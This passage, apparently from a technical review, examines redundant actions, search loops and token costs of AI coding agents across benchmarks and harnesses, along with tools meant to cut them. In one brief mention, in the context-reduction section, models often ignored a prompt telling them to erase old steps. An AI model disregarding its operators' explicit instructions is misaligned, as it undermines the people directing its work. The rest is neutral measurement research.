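The rate for duplicate steps is much lower than the 79 to 98 percent of tasks in which Hu and colleagues found at least one repeat. The two studies used different tasks, agents and rules for counting repeats. The rules used by He and colleagues exempt validation reruns, and may not treat a request for 20 lines from the middle of a file the agent has already read in full as similar enough to count. Together, the results suggest that nearly every run contains some repetition, but that a substantial minority contain repetition that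 a reviewer would call a defect in context.

The detector labels steps as dead in hindsight, so the 42 percent rate probably includes some reasonable checks, such as reading a configuration file that turned out to contain nothing relevant.

### Where the tokens go on larger tasks

In SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used nearly as many model calls to find a problem as to fix it. Bai and colleagues split its runs into phases and found that exploring the code took 30 percent of the calls, editing and debugging 34 percent, and validation 17 percent. The rest went to setup and final checks.

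On larger tasks, agents spend more of their effort finding the relevant code. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks based on enhancement proposals, the design documents in which open-source projects describe major changes. The proposals average about 5,000 words and the codebases 2.4 million lines. The reference solutions insert or delete about 5,500 lines on average by the team's count, compared with 300 for the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The best combinations resolved only 14 percent of the tasks.

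An average attempt used 1.60 million input tokens, not counting cache reads, and generated 146,000 tokens. Finding the relevant code took 52.4 percent of the input and 45.4 percent of the generated tokens. Verification took 26.4 percent of the input. Editing took 19.8 percent of the input but 35.1 percent of the generated tokens, because the model has to write the new code.

Agents also continue searching after their first solution fails a check. During these repairs, finding code still took 39.5 percent of the input, while verification's share rose from 23.5 to 36.6 percent. Some of this later searching probably returns to code the agent has already read, but the phase totals do not separate first reads from repeats. A large share for searching is also not necessarily wasteful when an agent has to search millions of lines of code.

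In the failed runs that Peng and colleagues analyzed, the most common faults during repairs were fixes that the agent never checked and repeated attempts that did not solve the problem. Retrying a failed action without changing anything was less common. An agent on tasks of this size may therefore be stuck even when each attempt is different, and a detector that looks only for identical calls will miss this.

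The distribution is very different when there is no existing code to search. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatDev, a system of agents that play roles in a software company, such as programmer and tester. The study used GPT-5 for every role and gave the system 30 small programs to write from scratch, ranging from a Fibonacci generator to a chess game. Code review took 59.4 percent of the tokens on average, while writing the initial code took only 8.6 percent. Reviews used so many tokens because the agents passed the full code back and forth. This is also repetition, but it comes from the way ChatDev organizes its conversations and would not appear as a repeated read or test.

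Harder tasks do not necessarily lead to more repeats. Hu and colleagues also ran their four combinations on 200 newer tasks from Verified and on 100 tasks from Pro, favoring expensive ones. The number of flagged actions per task can be calculated from the changes they report in a later experiment. Claude Code made about three on Verified and two on Pro. Mini-SWE-agent's figures fell from about 10 to 5 with Sonnet 4.6, from 15 to 9 with MiniMax-M3 and from 13 to 6 with Qwen-3.5 Plus. Yet all four combinations needed more model calls on Pro.

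Part of this decline may come from the detectors. The rule for scripts was designed mainly for Python, and many Pro tasks use other languages, so the rule may miss near-copies there. But rereads, which should depend less on the language, also became less frequent in all three Mini-SWE-agent combinations, probably because agents used many of their extra calls on files they had not yet seen. If so, a larger codebase can add calls to a run without making it more repetitive.

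### How much of the cost comes from repetition

The flagged actions cost little per task. Claude Code averaged 52 cents per task on the 300 original tasks, so its 6.86 percent comes to about 4 cents. For Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-agent, the amount is about 12 cents out of 55. A company that ran 100,000 such tasks would pay roughly $12,000 for flagged actions with Mini-SWE-agent and $4,000 with Claude Code.

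These estimates include some useful actions, but they omit partly overlapping reads, the older context that the agent has to process again with each extra call, and whatever the agent does in response to an unnecessary result. When Hu and colleagues later tried to reduce repetition with new tools and instructions, the total cost changed by about 2.8 times as much as the flagged cost on Verified and 1.3 times as much on Pro. The new tools and instructions may also have reduced other unnecessary work, so these ratios do not isolate the effect of repetition.

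Even so, repetition is unlikely to explain most of the variation in cost. Suppose one run costs twice as much as another, similar to the gap Bai and colleagues found between attempts by the same agent on the same task. If repeats made up a quarter of the expensive run and none of the cheap one, removing them would close only half of the gap. The other half would have to come from actions that returned something new, such as longer searches, failed fixes and additional checks. Detectors of repeated actions miss this work, and some of it may have been worth its cost.

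## Whether redundant work predicts failure

In the study by Hu and colleagues, most runs contained a repeat and most runs succeeded, so repetition alone cannot distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Failed runs could still contain more repetition, or a more serious kind. Shu and colleagues looked for such a difference by comparing how often TraceProbe's patterns occur in resolved and failed runs.

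### Search loops in resolved and failed runs

The team ran five combinations of harness and model on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The combinations were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and the open-source harness OpenCode with each of those models and with GLM-5. Of the 2,500 runs, 1,815 resolved the task. A search loop, meaning at least ten searches or reads in a row, occurred in 41.1 percent of resolved runs and 56.1 percent of failed ones.

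Shu and colleagues express this difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of a search loop were 0.411/0.589 = 0.698 in resolved runs and 0.561/0.439 = 1.278 in failed runs, so the odds ratio is 0.698/1.278, or about 0.55. A ratio of 1 would mean no link, and a ratio below 1 means the pattern is more common in failed runs.

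The odds ratio is the same in the other direction, so a run with a search loop has 0.55 times the odds of success of a run without one. The team's figures imply that 66 percent of runs with a loop resolved the task, compared with 78 percent of the others, so runs with a loop were about 15 percent less likely to succeed, not 45 percent.

| Pattern | Resolved runs, Verified | Failed runs, Verified | Odds ratio, Verified | Odds ratio, Pro |
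|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Re-read churn | 34.0% | 44.7% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Tool oscillation | 5.0% | 8.8% | 0.55 | 1.34 |
| Redundant search | 9.6% | 11.4% | 0.83 | 1.19 |

The last column comes from a transfer test, in which the team applied the same detectors and thresholds to 1,330 runs on the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Search loops were more common there, occurring in 65.0 percent of runs, and were still associated with failure. The association weakened for re-read churn and reversed for redundant search and tool oscillation.

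The reversals are weak evidence that these patterns help on harder tasks. Only about 180 of the Pro runs contained a redundant search, and about 64 contained tool oscillation. A rough calculation that treats the runs as independent suggests that chance could explain both reversals, as well as the link between redundant search and failure on Verified.

The search loop has the most stable link with failure, but it requires the least repetition of any pattern. Redundant search, which requires an agent to repeat the same query, has the weakest link with failure on Verified. These results therefore connect failure more firmly with long searching than with redundancy.

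The benchmarks' flawed tests probably make the links look weaker than they are, because they place some efficient, correct runs among the failures.

### How task difficulty can create a link

Search loops become more common as tasks get harder. They occurred in 34.2 percent of runs on tasks that human reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes, 49.5 percent on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 67.6 percent on longer tasks. Agents also fail more often on harder tasks, so difficulty alone can create a correlation between loops and failure.

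Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones. It succeeds in 90 of the easy runs and 40 of the hard ones. It loops in 20 of the easy runs and 60 of the hard ones, and within each group, successful and failed runs are equally likely to contain a loop.

| | Successes | Successes with a loop | Failures | Failures with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
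| Hard tasks | 40 | 24 (60%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| All tasks | 130 | 42 (32%) | 70 | 38 (54%) |

Across all tasks, 32 percent of successes and 54 percent of failures contain a loop. This gives an odds ratio of 0.40, further from 1 than the real figure of 0.55, even though looping is unrelated to success among tasks of equal difficulty. The association arises because the hard tasks supply most of the failures and most of the loops.

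The same method can estimate how much of the real gap comes from difficulty. The agents resolved 85 percent of tasks in the easiest group, 69 percent in the middle group and 40 percent in the hardest. If loops were unrelated to success within each group, they would appear in 43.5 percent of resolved runs and 49.8 percent of failed ones, a gap of about 6 percentage points. Shu and colleagues observed a gap of 15 points.

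The other 9 points could reflect a real link, or they could come from differences in difficulty that the three groups don't capture. Bai and colleagues found that human ratings of difficulty correspond only weakly to the number of tokens agents use. About 7 percent of the tasks rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. The five combinations of harness and model also differ in both success rates and working habits, which could create a link just as difficulty could.

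*Reveree* (2026) studied agents that reverse-engineer programs for security competitions. Failed runs contained more repeated commands than solved runs, with a Cliff's delta of −0.36 to −0.48. Across all pairs of one solved and one failed run, this is the share in which the solved run repeats more, minus the share in which the failed run does. The difference is substantial, but the comparison pools easy and hard challenges, so part of the difference may reflect difficulty.

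### Comparing different agents on the same task

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested whether long runs, another apparent sign of failure, are still associated with it after controlling for difficulty. They collected 9,374 runs on SWE-bench Verified by 19 agents, covering eight harnesses and 14 models. All 19 agents had longer failed runs than successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent.

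The result reversed when runs were compared on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents resolved and others did not. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63 percent of the tasks. The first comparison had mixed the effects of length and difficulty, because every agent took more steps on harder tasks.

The second comparison also has a weakness. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the successful and failed runs on a task always came from different agents. If a strong agent habitually takes 50 steps and a weak one takes 35, the successful run will be longer on every task that only the strong agent solves, even if the extra steps contribute nothing. The reversal therefore shows that length is a poor sign of failure, but not that an agent would succeed more often if it worked longer.

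Mehtiyev and Assunção found clearer differences in the order of work. Across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later tended to resolve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to resolve fewer tasks (−0.78), while those that spent more of the whole run on tests and other validation tended to resolve more (0.50). One clear exception was the harness Trae with the model Doubao, which resolved about 78 percent of the tasks with almost no validation.

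These are also comparisons between agents, so they may partly reflect the quality of the models. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on both simple and complex tasks and resolved 15 percent of them, but it was older and weaker than most of the other models. Each agent kept roughly the same habits whether the required patch was small or large.

The correlations seem to conflict with the evidence about search loops. An agent that reads for ten steps before its first edit triggers the search loop detector, yet the agents that read first were more successful. Both findings can hold, because a capable agent may read extensively on every task and even more on the tasks it fails.

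The length of a run and the repetition in it can reveal little without the order of events. For example, two runs on an Astropy issue each took 32 steps and included a cycle of failed fixes. Kimi K2, working in the harness CodeSweep, explored the code first, then went through several rounds of edits and failed tests before reaching a passing test. GPT-4, working in SWE-agent, edited the code at its first step and then alternated between new edits and runtime errors until the end.

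Shu and colleagues aligned each failed run with a successful run on the same task and recorded whether the two differed in three respects: the files the agent explored or changed, the stability of its edits, and the way it completed the work. Edit stability is the closest of the three to redundancy because it covers rewrites and repeated failed actions.

The clearest result comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which was run in both Claude Code and OpenCode. In 52 comparisons of a failed run with a successful one, the two runs differed in edit stability 15 percent of the time, close to the 13 percent in a wider comparison of the two harnesses that was not limited to failures. They differed in completing the work 38 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent in the wider comparison, and in file choice 38 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent. The failures therefore stood out more by where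 the agent worked and how it finished than by repeated failed actions.

When GPT-5.4 ran in Codex and OpenCode, its choice of files differed between the two harnesses in 95 percent of the comparisons involving a failure and in 93 percent of the wider set. File choice thus depended on the harness almost regardless of the result, so a difference between a failed run and a successful one can come from the harness and have nothing to do with the failure.

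### Comparing repeated runs by the same agent

To control for both the task and the agent, researchers need to run the same agent on the same task several times. These runs are informative only if some succeed and others fail, which often happens. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, looked at each model's first three valid attempts at each task. In 28 percent of cases, the three attempts included both a success and a failure.

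Bai and colleagues made this kind of comparison by ranking their four runs per model and task from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then stopped rising. In a parallel analysis based on output tokens, accuracy fell at the higher costs. Yet repeated views and edits increased sharply with cost.

The small initial rise in accuracy may mean that some of the cheapest runs ended too early, for example before the agent had checked its patch. Beyond that point, accuracy did not measurably improve as cost rose. This analysis relates repetition to cost and not directly to success, so it does not show that repeated views and edits caused the failures among the expensive runs. If each repeat did serious harm, accuracy should have fallen clearly as repetition rose. Accuracy stayed level, which is more consistent with repeats mostly adding cost, although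 useful work in the longer runs could have offset some harm.

An agent may also repeat itself because it is already failing. Bai and colleagues compared the 100 tasks that none of their eight models solved with the 230 that all eight solved. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved tasks. The increase was less than 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognize tasks they cannot solve, so they keep exploring, retrying and rereading. If so, the amount of repetition partly measures how long an agent keeps working after it can no longer succeed.

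Agents differ greatly in how long they persist before failing. On the hard tasks in *ScienceIDE*, a Qwen model ran out of budget in 37 percent of attempts, and its unsuccessful attempts lasted 48.5 minutes on average. Claude Haiku never ran out of budget, and its unsuccessful attempts averaged 7.7 minutes. A detector that flags long, repetitive runs would catch many of Qwen's failures but miss most of Haiku's.

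### Longer runs without a longer unproductive ending

Developers can often set a model's reasoning effort, and raising it can lengthen runs without changing the model, harness or tasks. Badertdinov and Golubev compared effort levels for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, running each of 110 tasks twice at each level. The average number of actions rose from 31.3 at the lowest level to 54.4 at the highest.

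They also measured what they call the unproductive tail, the number of actions an agent takes after its last productive step. A productive step is either a successful change to a file other than a test or a passing test. For instance, if an agent passes a test, reads one more file and submits its patch, the tail is one action, because the submission does not count.

| Average per run | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
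|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 27.1 |
| Changing files | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Running tests | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Unproductive tail | 6.1 | 5.6 |

More than half of the additional actions were exploring and reading. The agent also reviewed its changes more often, for instance by listing the differences from the original code. It did this after its final edit in 13 percent of runs at the lowest setting and 67 percent at the highest.

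The estimated change in the tail was −0.5 actions (95 percent confidence interval −5.6 to 2.5), so the data are compatible with a moderate increase. But even an increase of 2.5 actions would leave the tail at about 16 percent of the longer runs, compared with 19 percent at the lowest setting. The agent therefore did not reach 54 actions mainly by continuing after its work was done.

The tail is an imperfect measure of waste. It counts a careful final review as unproductive if the review follows the last passing test, and it misses needless rereads in the middle of a run, so some of the additional reading may be repeats. Still, the comparison shows that a run can become much longer for reasons other than the agent getting stuck.

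Successful runs also vary greatly in length from one model to another. Badertdinov and Golubev examined three tasks that both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved in all five of their runs, using the same harness. On one of them, in a code library for YouTube Music, Opus 5 averaged 67.2 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.6. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.6 Sol read up to 800 lines at once, while Opus 5 made many narrower requests.

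### What happens in failed runs

Two studies from 2025 looked more closely at failure, although their agents are now old. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, examined 40 runs each from RepairAgent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover. About ten runs per agent succeeded. The researchers compared each action with the one before it and labelled it a repetition if the agent took the same action again unchanged.

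| Share of consecutive actions that were repetitions | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 7.3% |

Repetition was more common in failed runs for all three agents, but the samples are small. AutoCodeRover's runs averaged only six steps, so its successful runs contain about 50 pairs of consecutive actions. Even at the rate seen in its failed runs, those pairs would include only three or four repetitions on average. The tasks also varied in difficulty, and Bouzenia and Pradel do not claim that repetition caused the failures.

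RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22. Much of this gap arises because RepairAgent continues until it finds a fix or reaches a limit of 40 steps, so failure itself almost guarantees a long run. By contrast, OpenHands used more input tokens in successful runs than in failed ones.

Bouzenia and Pradel also checked whether the result of each action influenced the next one. In RepairAgent's successful runs, 0.9 percent of results had no influence, compared with 6.5 percent in its failed runs. This measure comes closer to separating useful retries from pointless ones. Searching again is a response to the result if the first search found nothing, but it ignores the result if the first search found the right function.

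In one run, RepairAgent had a plausible fix at step 5, tried to refine it and submitted an empty fix by mistake. It then became confused about whether its earlier fix had worked. The run continued to step 38, although the correct patch was available at step 6. A count of repeated actions would include many unsuccessful attempts from this run, even though the agent had already solved the programming problem.

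In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) studied OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. Failed runs were on average 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. Like the first comparison by Mehtiyev and Assunção, these figures do not control for task difficulty.

The failures also varied more in length than the successes. On Verified, OpenHands averaged 54 steps in successful runs and 99 in failed ones, but the shortest failure took only 24. Majgaonkar and colleagues infer that there are two kinds of failure, one in which the agent fails fairly quickly and one in which it continues for a long and unpredictable time. Redundant work is more likely in the second kind.

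Most failed runs still changed every file that the reference solution changed (73 to 81 percent on Lite and 59 to 67 percent on Verified). Many agents therefore found the right files but made the wrong changes, which may involve no repetition.

A SymPy issue about dividing polynomials shows that an agent can also be stuck without repeating itself. OpenHands and Prometheus both reproduced the error but wrongly blamed the handling of symbols. Their fixes produced new errors, which they tried to patch with more code. Each attempt was different, but neither agent gave up its original diagnosis. SWE-agent solved the issue by adding a check on the result of the division.

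### What a loop reveals about one run or many

A loop is weak evidence that a particular run will fail. In the data from Shu and colleagues, 27 percent of all runs on Verified failed, compared with 34 percent of runs with a search loop and 22 percent of runs without one. A developer who sees a loop therefore has some reason to be more concerned, but the run will probably still succeed.

A search loop is a poor reason to stop a run automatically. A harness that ended every run at its first search loop would have stopped 384 runs that failed, but also 746 that succeeded. The resolve rate would have fallen from 73 to 43 percent, unless some of the successful agents had already written a correct patch when the loop began. Warning the agent and letting it continue is much less risky.

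What an agent does after a loop is a better sign of whether it will fail than the loop itself. Two agents described earlier kept rerunning Django tests. One looked up the right command and finished the task, while the other never applied a new patch and failed. When an agent returns to an earlier phase of work, such as searching for the fault after editing the code, Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether its last action before the return succeeded. If that action failed, the return probably reflects a problem with the agent's reasoning or use of tools, but if it succeeded, the agent may be moving on to the next part of a difficult task.

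Loop rates across many runs are more useful, provided the comparison is fair. If the same agent loops in a third of its runs on one group of tasks and two-thirds on another, the second group is probably harder for it. If the loop rate rises after the instructions change, while the tasks and model stay the same, the new instructions are a plausible cause, and the runs with loops are a sensible place to start investigating.

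Comparisons between harnesses are less reliable. Shu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same Pro tasks in Claude Code and OpenCode, with similar resolve rates. But re-read churn appeared in 16.9 percent of the Claude Code runs and 43.6 percent of the OpenCode runs, so a much higher rate in one harness doesn't necessarily mean that it is using a weaker model.

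## Waste caused by tools and lost context

The gap in re-read churn between OpenCode and Claude Code suggests that the harness causes part of the waste. The comparison by Hu and colleagues also suggests this. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, the three repeated behaviors accounted for about 21 percent of the cost in Mini-SWE-agent and 7 percent in Claude Code.

### How the harness changes what a model does

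The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 does not perfectly isolate the effect of the harness, because Claude Code gives some work to subagents that use the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. On the 200 newer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Haiku made about 4.8 of the 24.8 model calls per task. The two combinations still performed similarly, resolving 77 and 74 percent of the original 300 tasks at nearly the same average cost.

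Claude Code's built-in instructions probably explain part of the gap between Claude Code and Mini-SWE-agent. They tell the model to edit existing files rather than create new ones. Agents in Claude Code created 0.21 draft files per task, compared with 2.72 to 7.07 in the three Mini-SWE-agent combinations. Rerunning tests on unchanged code was the one behavior that was about as frequent in Claude Code as in Mini-SWE-agent, and Hu and colleagues found no built-in instruction against it. This pattern suggests that the instructions have an effect, but Hu and colleagues did not remove them one at a time to confirm it.

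Claude Code repeated fewer actions than Mini-SWE-agent but was not much cheaper. Without the flagged actions, the average task would have cost about 48 cents in Claude Code and 44 cents in Mini-SWE-agent. The long instructions and tool descriptions that Claude Code sends with every call may explain some of that difference.

A harness can also reduce one wasteful pattern while increasing another. In the Pro runs that Shu and colleagues compared, Claude Code had less re-read churn than OpenCode. But in 49.6 percent of Claude Code runs, the agent wrote to files at least five times without first using a planning tool, compared with 0.4 percent of OpenCode runs. Part of the difference in churn may come from the size of each read, since a harness that encourages short reads will trigger the detector more often.

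The effect of a harness also depends on the model. On Verified, failed actions made up 17.6 percent of GPT-5.4's median run in OpenCode and 8.0 percent in Codex. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 4.4 percent in OpenCode and 3.3 percent in Claude Code.

### Why agents reread code

Hu and colleagues sorted the rereads in their 1,200 trajectories by the situation they occurred in. If a reread fitted several rows of the table below, they counted it only in the topmost one.

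| Share of rereads | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | Mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subagent had read the code | 50% | – | – | – |
| Directly before or after a patch | 9% | 26% | 18% | 20% |
| Within an unbroken series of reads | 26% | 30% | 17% | 47% |
| At least ten steps after the first read | 11% | 27% | 52% | 25% |
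| Other | 3% | 17% | 13% | 9% |

When a subagent reads a file and returns only a summary, the main agent has to open the file itself to edit a function that the subagent found. The detector still flags this as a reread.

**Edits without feedback.** In Mini-SWE-agent, the model changes files with shell commands such as sed or short scripts. These edits can fail without an error message, as in the Django run described earlier. Agents therefore reread code before an edit to find the exact lines, or afterwards to check the result. Claude Code's editing tools return the updated code, which makes many of these checks unnecessary. Over 300 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 reread code next to a patch 274 times in Mini-SWE-agent and 56 times in Claude Code.

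**Missing line numbers.** In Mini-SWE-agent, agents often print a whole file with `cat`, which omits line numbers by default. They then search the file or print part of it again to find a line's exact position. Claude Code's read tool numbers every line, but agents in Mini-SWE-agent can also avoid the second read by printing line numbers, for instance with `cat -n`. Qwen-3.5 Plus made 897 rereads within a series of reads, nearly three times as many as Sonnet 4.6 made with the same tools.

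**Old context.** Hu and colleagues inspected rereads that came ten or more steps after the first read and concluded that the earlier text had become less salient during long debugging loops. A harness that keeps every old result in the context adds to the problem, but the model also determines how long the loop lasts.

The overall totals understate the difference between the two harnesses. Excluding rereads of code that a subagent had seen, Claude Code's average drops from 2.15 per task to about 1.1, less than a third of the 3.45 for Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-agent. Rereads next to a patch account for 31 percent of this larger gap, rereads after ten or more steps for 28 percent, and rereads within a series of reads for 20 percent.

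Even so, the model matters, since Qwen-3.5 Plus reread code nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools.

### CodeGraph reduced rereads but not cost

If poor search tools cause rereads, a better search tool should reduce them. Hu and colleagues tested CodeGraph, an open-source program that indexes a project's functions and classes and how they relate, such as which function calls which. An agent can look up a function by name and get its complete code, so it has less reason to print a whole file and then read part of it again.

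The table shows the changes from adding CodeGraph to Claude Code. The Pro figures cover the 87 of 100 tasks on which CodeGraph could run.

| Change per task | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads | −84% | −76% |
| All model calls | −20% | −23% |
| Calls to Haiku 4.5 | from 4.8 to 0 | from 11.0 to 0 |
| Calls to Sonnet 4.6 | −0.4% | +8% |
| Total tokens | −1.7% | −0.4% |
| Cost | +8.3% | +12.2% |

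The cost increase on Verified is within normal variation between runs, but the increase on Pro is not. Resolve rates changed by less than two percentage points.

With CodeGraph, the agent made fewer calls, but costs did not fall because each call returned more text and the total number of tokens hardly changed. An average CodeGraph query returned about 5,200 tokens, compared with 313 for other retrievals on Verified and 643 on Pro. The main query returns the requested code along with its callers and dependencies.

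The agent also stopped using subagents, so Sonnet 4.6 processed the text that Haiku had processed before, at three times the price per token. If Haiku had handled about 14 percent of the tokens on Verified and 17 percent on Pro, this shift alone would explain the higher cost. Both shares are plausible, because Haiku had made 19 percent of the calls on Verified and 29 percent on Pro.

The loss of subagents also explains part of the drop in rereads. On the earlier 300 tasks, half of Claude Code's rereads were of code that a subagent had already seen, which cannot happen without subagents. Using subagents caused these rereads but saved money, because a cheap model did the broad search and the expensive model opened only the parts it needed.

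In Mini-SWE-agent, rereads increased in four of six settings (three models on two benchmarks). MiniMax-M3 made 6.75 CodeGraph queries per task on Verified, but its ordinary retrievals fell by only 3 percent, and its cost rose by 28 percent. Sonnet 4.6 replaced about a third of its ordinary retrievals on Verified with CodeGraph queries, but the long results used up the savings. Agents in both harnesses treated CodeGraph mainly as another way to read code. At most 7 percent of their queries were about relations between functions, which are the hardest information to get from ordinary search tools.

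### Removing old text from the context

Another approach is to leave the search tools alone and shorten the context. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, examined 100 runs by Trae with Claude 4 Sonnet and found three kinds of text that the agent no longer needed:

- Useless text never mattered to the task, such as a long list of passing tests.
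- Redundant text appears more than once. An edit command, for example, repeats the old code that the agent has already read, and the tool then repeats the new code in its reply.
- Expired text mattered for one step only, such as a file that the agent opened and ruled out.

An average run contained 48,400 distinct tokens over 40 steps, and tool results made up 63 percent of those tokens. Because the harness resent the history at every step, total input reached about a million tokens.

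The team first gave the agent a tool for erasing old steps. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often ignored it and carried on with the task, even when the prompt told them to erase. The team then built AgentDiet, which assigns the job to a separate, cheaper model. In one configuration, when the agent reaches step 10, the cheaper model receives steps 7 to 10 and may shorten only step 8. It replaces the text it removes with a brief note. In one case, it cut a test result from 1,995 tokens to 259 by omitting the passing tests and keeping the failure.

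The delay gives the agent time to use a result before AgentDiet removes it. It also limits how much of the prompt cache is lost. Changing old text invalidates the cache from that point onwards, but only two steps follow the one that AgentDiet changes. AgentDiet skips short steps, where the savings would not cover its own cost.

AgentDiet reduced input tokens by 39.9 to 59.7 percent and total cost by 21.1 to 35.9 percent across two models and two benchmarks, without lowering the agent's performance. The total cost includes whatever the agents spent retrieving deleted text again.

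### When a shorter context costs more

Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment with the opposite result in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a case study of token spending at the software company JetBrains. Removing 38.4 percent of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8 percent, which they attribute to the extra turns the agent used for diagnosis and for rereading the removed content.

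Weinberger and Hozez (2026) report the experiment in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*. They work for PointFive, which describes itself as an AI efficiency company (PointFive, 2026) and so has a commercial interest in how customers measure savings. They ran Claude Code on 103 tasks using three models, with and without several programs that shorten or alter the context. The most aggressive compressor intercepted shell commands and shortened or reordered their output before the model received it. The 6.8 percent increase has a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.8 to 11.3 percent, and success rates did not measurably change.

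Compression could save very little in this experiment. The runs averaged only 4.5 turns, and the harness's instructions and tool descriptions accounted for 75 percent of the cost. Tool results accounted for 3.3 percent, so removing 38.4 percent of them could reduce the bill by about 1.3 percent. Runs with the compressor also took 5 percent more turns on average. Cache reads made up 35 percent of the bill, so if they rose in proportion to turns, they would add about 1.8 percent to it and outweigh the savings.

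The evidence that agents reread the missing text is weaker. With the compressor, agents made their first edit about one turn later, went back to searching more often after an edit, and spent 301 more tokens per run on repeated searches. Weinberger and Hozez present these as associations, not proof of causation. In their analysis of 100 tasks with Haiku 4.5, the compressor removed less than 0.1 percent of the tool output on 87 tasks, so agents can hardly have spent much effort recovering missing text on those tasks. The compressor also reordered search results and added hints about relevant files, which could have changed the agents' behavior in other ways.

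Differences between the two experiments explain why AgentDiet could save so much more. Its agents took about 40 steps, and tool results formed most of their history. At the cache prices in the first section, a token that arrives on the first of 40 calls costs as much as 5.15 ordinary input tokens by the end, compared with 1.60 in a run of 4.5 turns. AgentDiet also waits until the agent has used a result, while the compressor shortens results before the agent sees them. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes the same risk in Copilot, where a brief tool response can lead to extra calls if it omits something the agent needs.

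Compression can also cause errors that rereading won't fix. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents sent search results to a shell command that counted matches. The compressor had replaced the list with a ranked summary, so the command returned a wrong answer without an error message. This accounted for all four genuine task failures with the compressor in that round. Weinberger and Hozez then changed the compressor to preserve the order and content of results whenever another command would process them.

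The same program can have opposite effects in two harnesses. Headroom, which modifies requests on their way to the provider, raised costs by 48.4 percent in Claude Code but lowered them by 12.5 percent in a later test with Codex. Headroom recorded no compression in either test, so something else must have changed the costs, such as caching or the agent's behavior. The tests also used different models, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the harnesses alone.

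Sepidband and colleagues compared several ways to reduce token use, including their own planning tool. Methods that eliminated repeated interactions generally saved more than methods that used substantial computation to shorten the context. Extra calls and cache updates can cancel the benefit of a shorter context.

### A 5- to 30-fold difference in cost per success

The August 2026 study by Weinberger and Hozez found the largest reported cost gap between harnesses. With the same models, tasks and prompts, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per successful task as PI.DEV. Success rates were similar, so nearly all of the gap came from the cost of each run.

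Claude Code used 2 to 7 times as many turns as PI.DEV, and each turn included its opening text, which is 12 to 15 times as long. If that text were the entire context, Claude Code would have processed 24 to 105 times as much input. The actual ratio is lower because the context also includes file contents, tool results and the model's own output, which do not grow in proportion to the opening text. A detector of redundant steps will miss much of this gap because the opening text is not an action by the agent.

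Agents spent some of the extra turns on testing. About half of all tool calls in Claude Code ran tests, compared with 22 percent in PI.DEV. If tool calls rose in proportion to turns, agents in Claude Code ran roughly 5 to 16 times as many tests. Success rates were similar, which suggests that most of these tests made no difference to the outcome. However, the study used 24 small coding tasks, where extra tests could do little to help. Most of the models came from companies other than Anthropic and connected to Claude Code through a translation program, so the gap may be smaller for the models that developers usually run in it.

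Agarwal and colleagues cite a practitioner's comparison that showed a smaller spread. When the same model built the same feature, the cost of a merged feature varied about 2.5-fold across harnesses.

The number of turns depends partly on how much an agent can do in one call. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared agents limited to Bash shell commands with agents that had a Python interface. It reports that the Python interface substantially shortened runs for all three models tested, and that most of the savings came from making fewer calls.

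Developers can also reduce token costs without changing the model or the harness. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TokenEconomizer* that agents repeatedly incur some of the same costs when they work on a series of tasks in one environment. Their external controller reduced the average token cost by 18.4 to 30.9 percent in Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI, with comparable success. The model may still be partly responsible for the waste, since a better model might have avoided those costs in the same harness.

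### Which rereads are sensible

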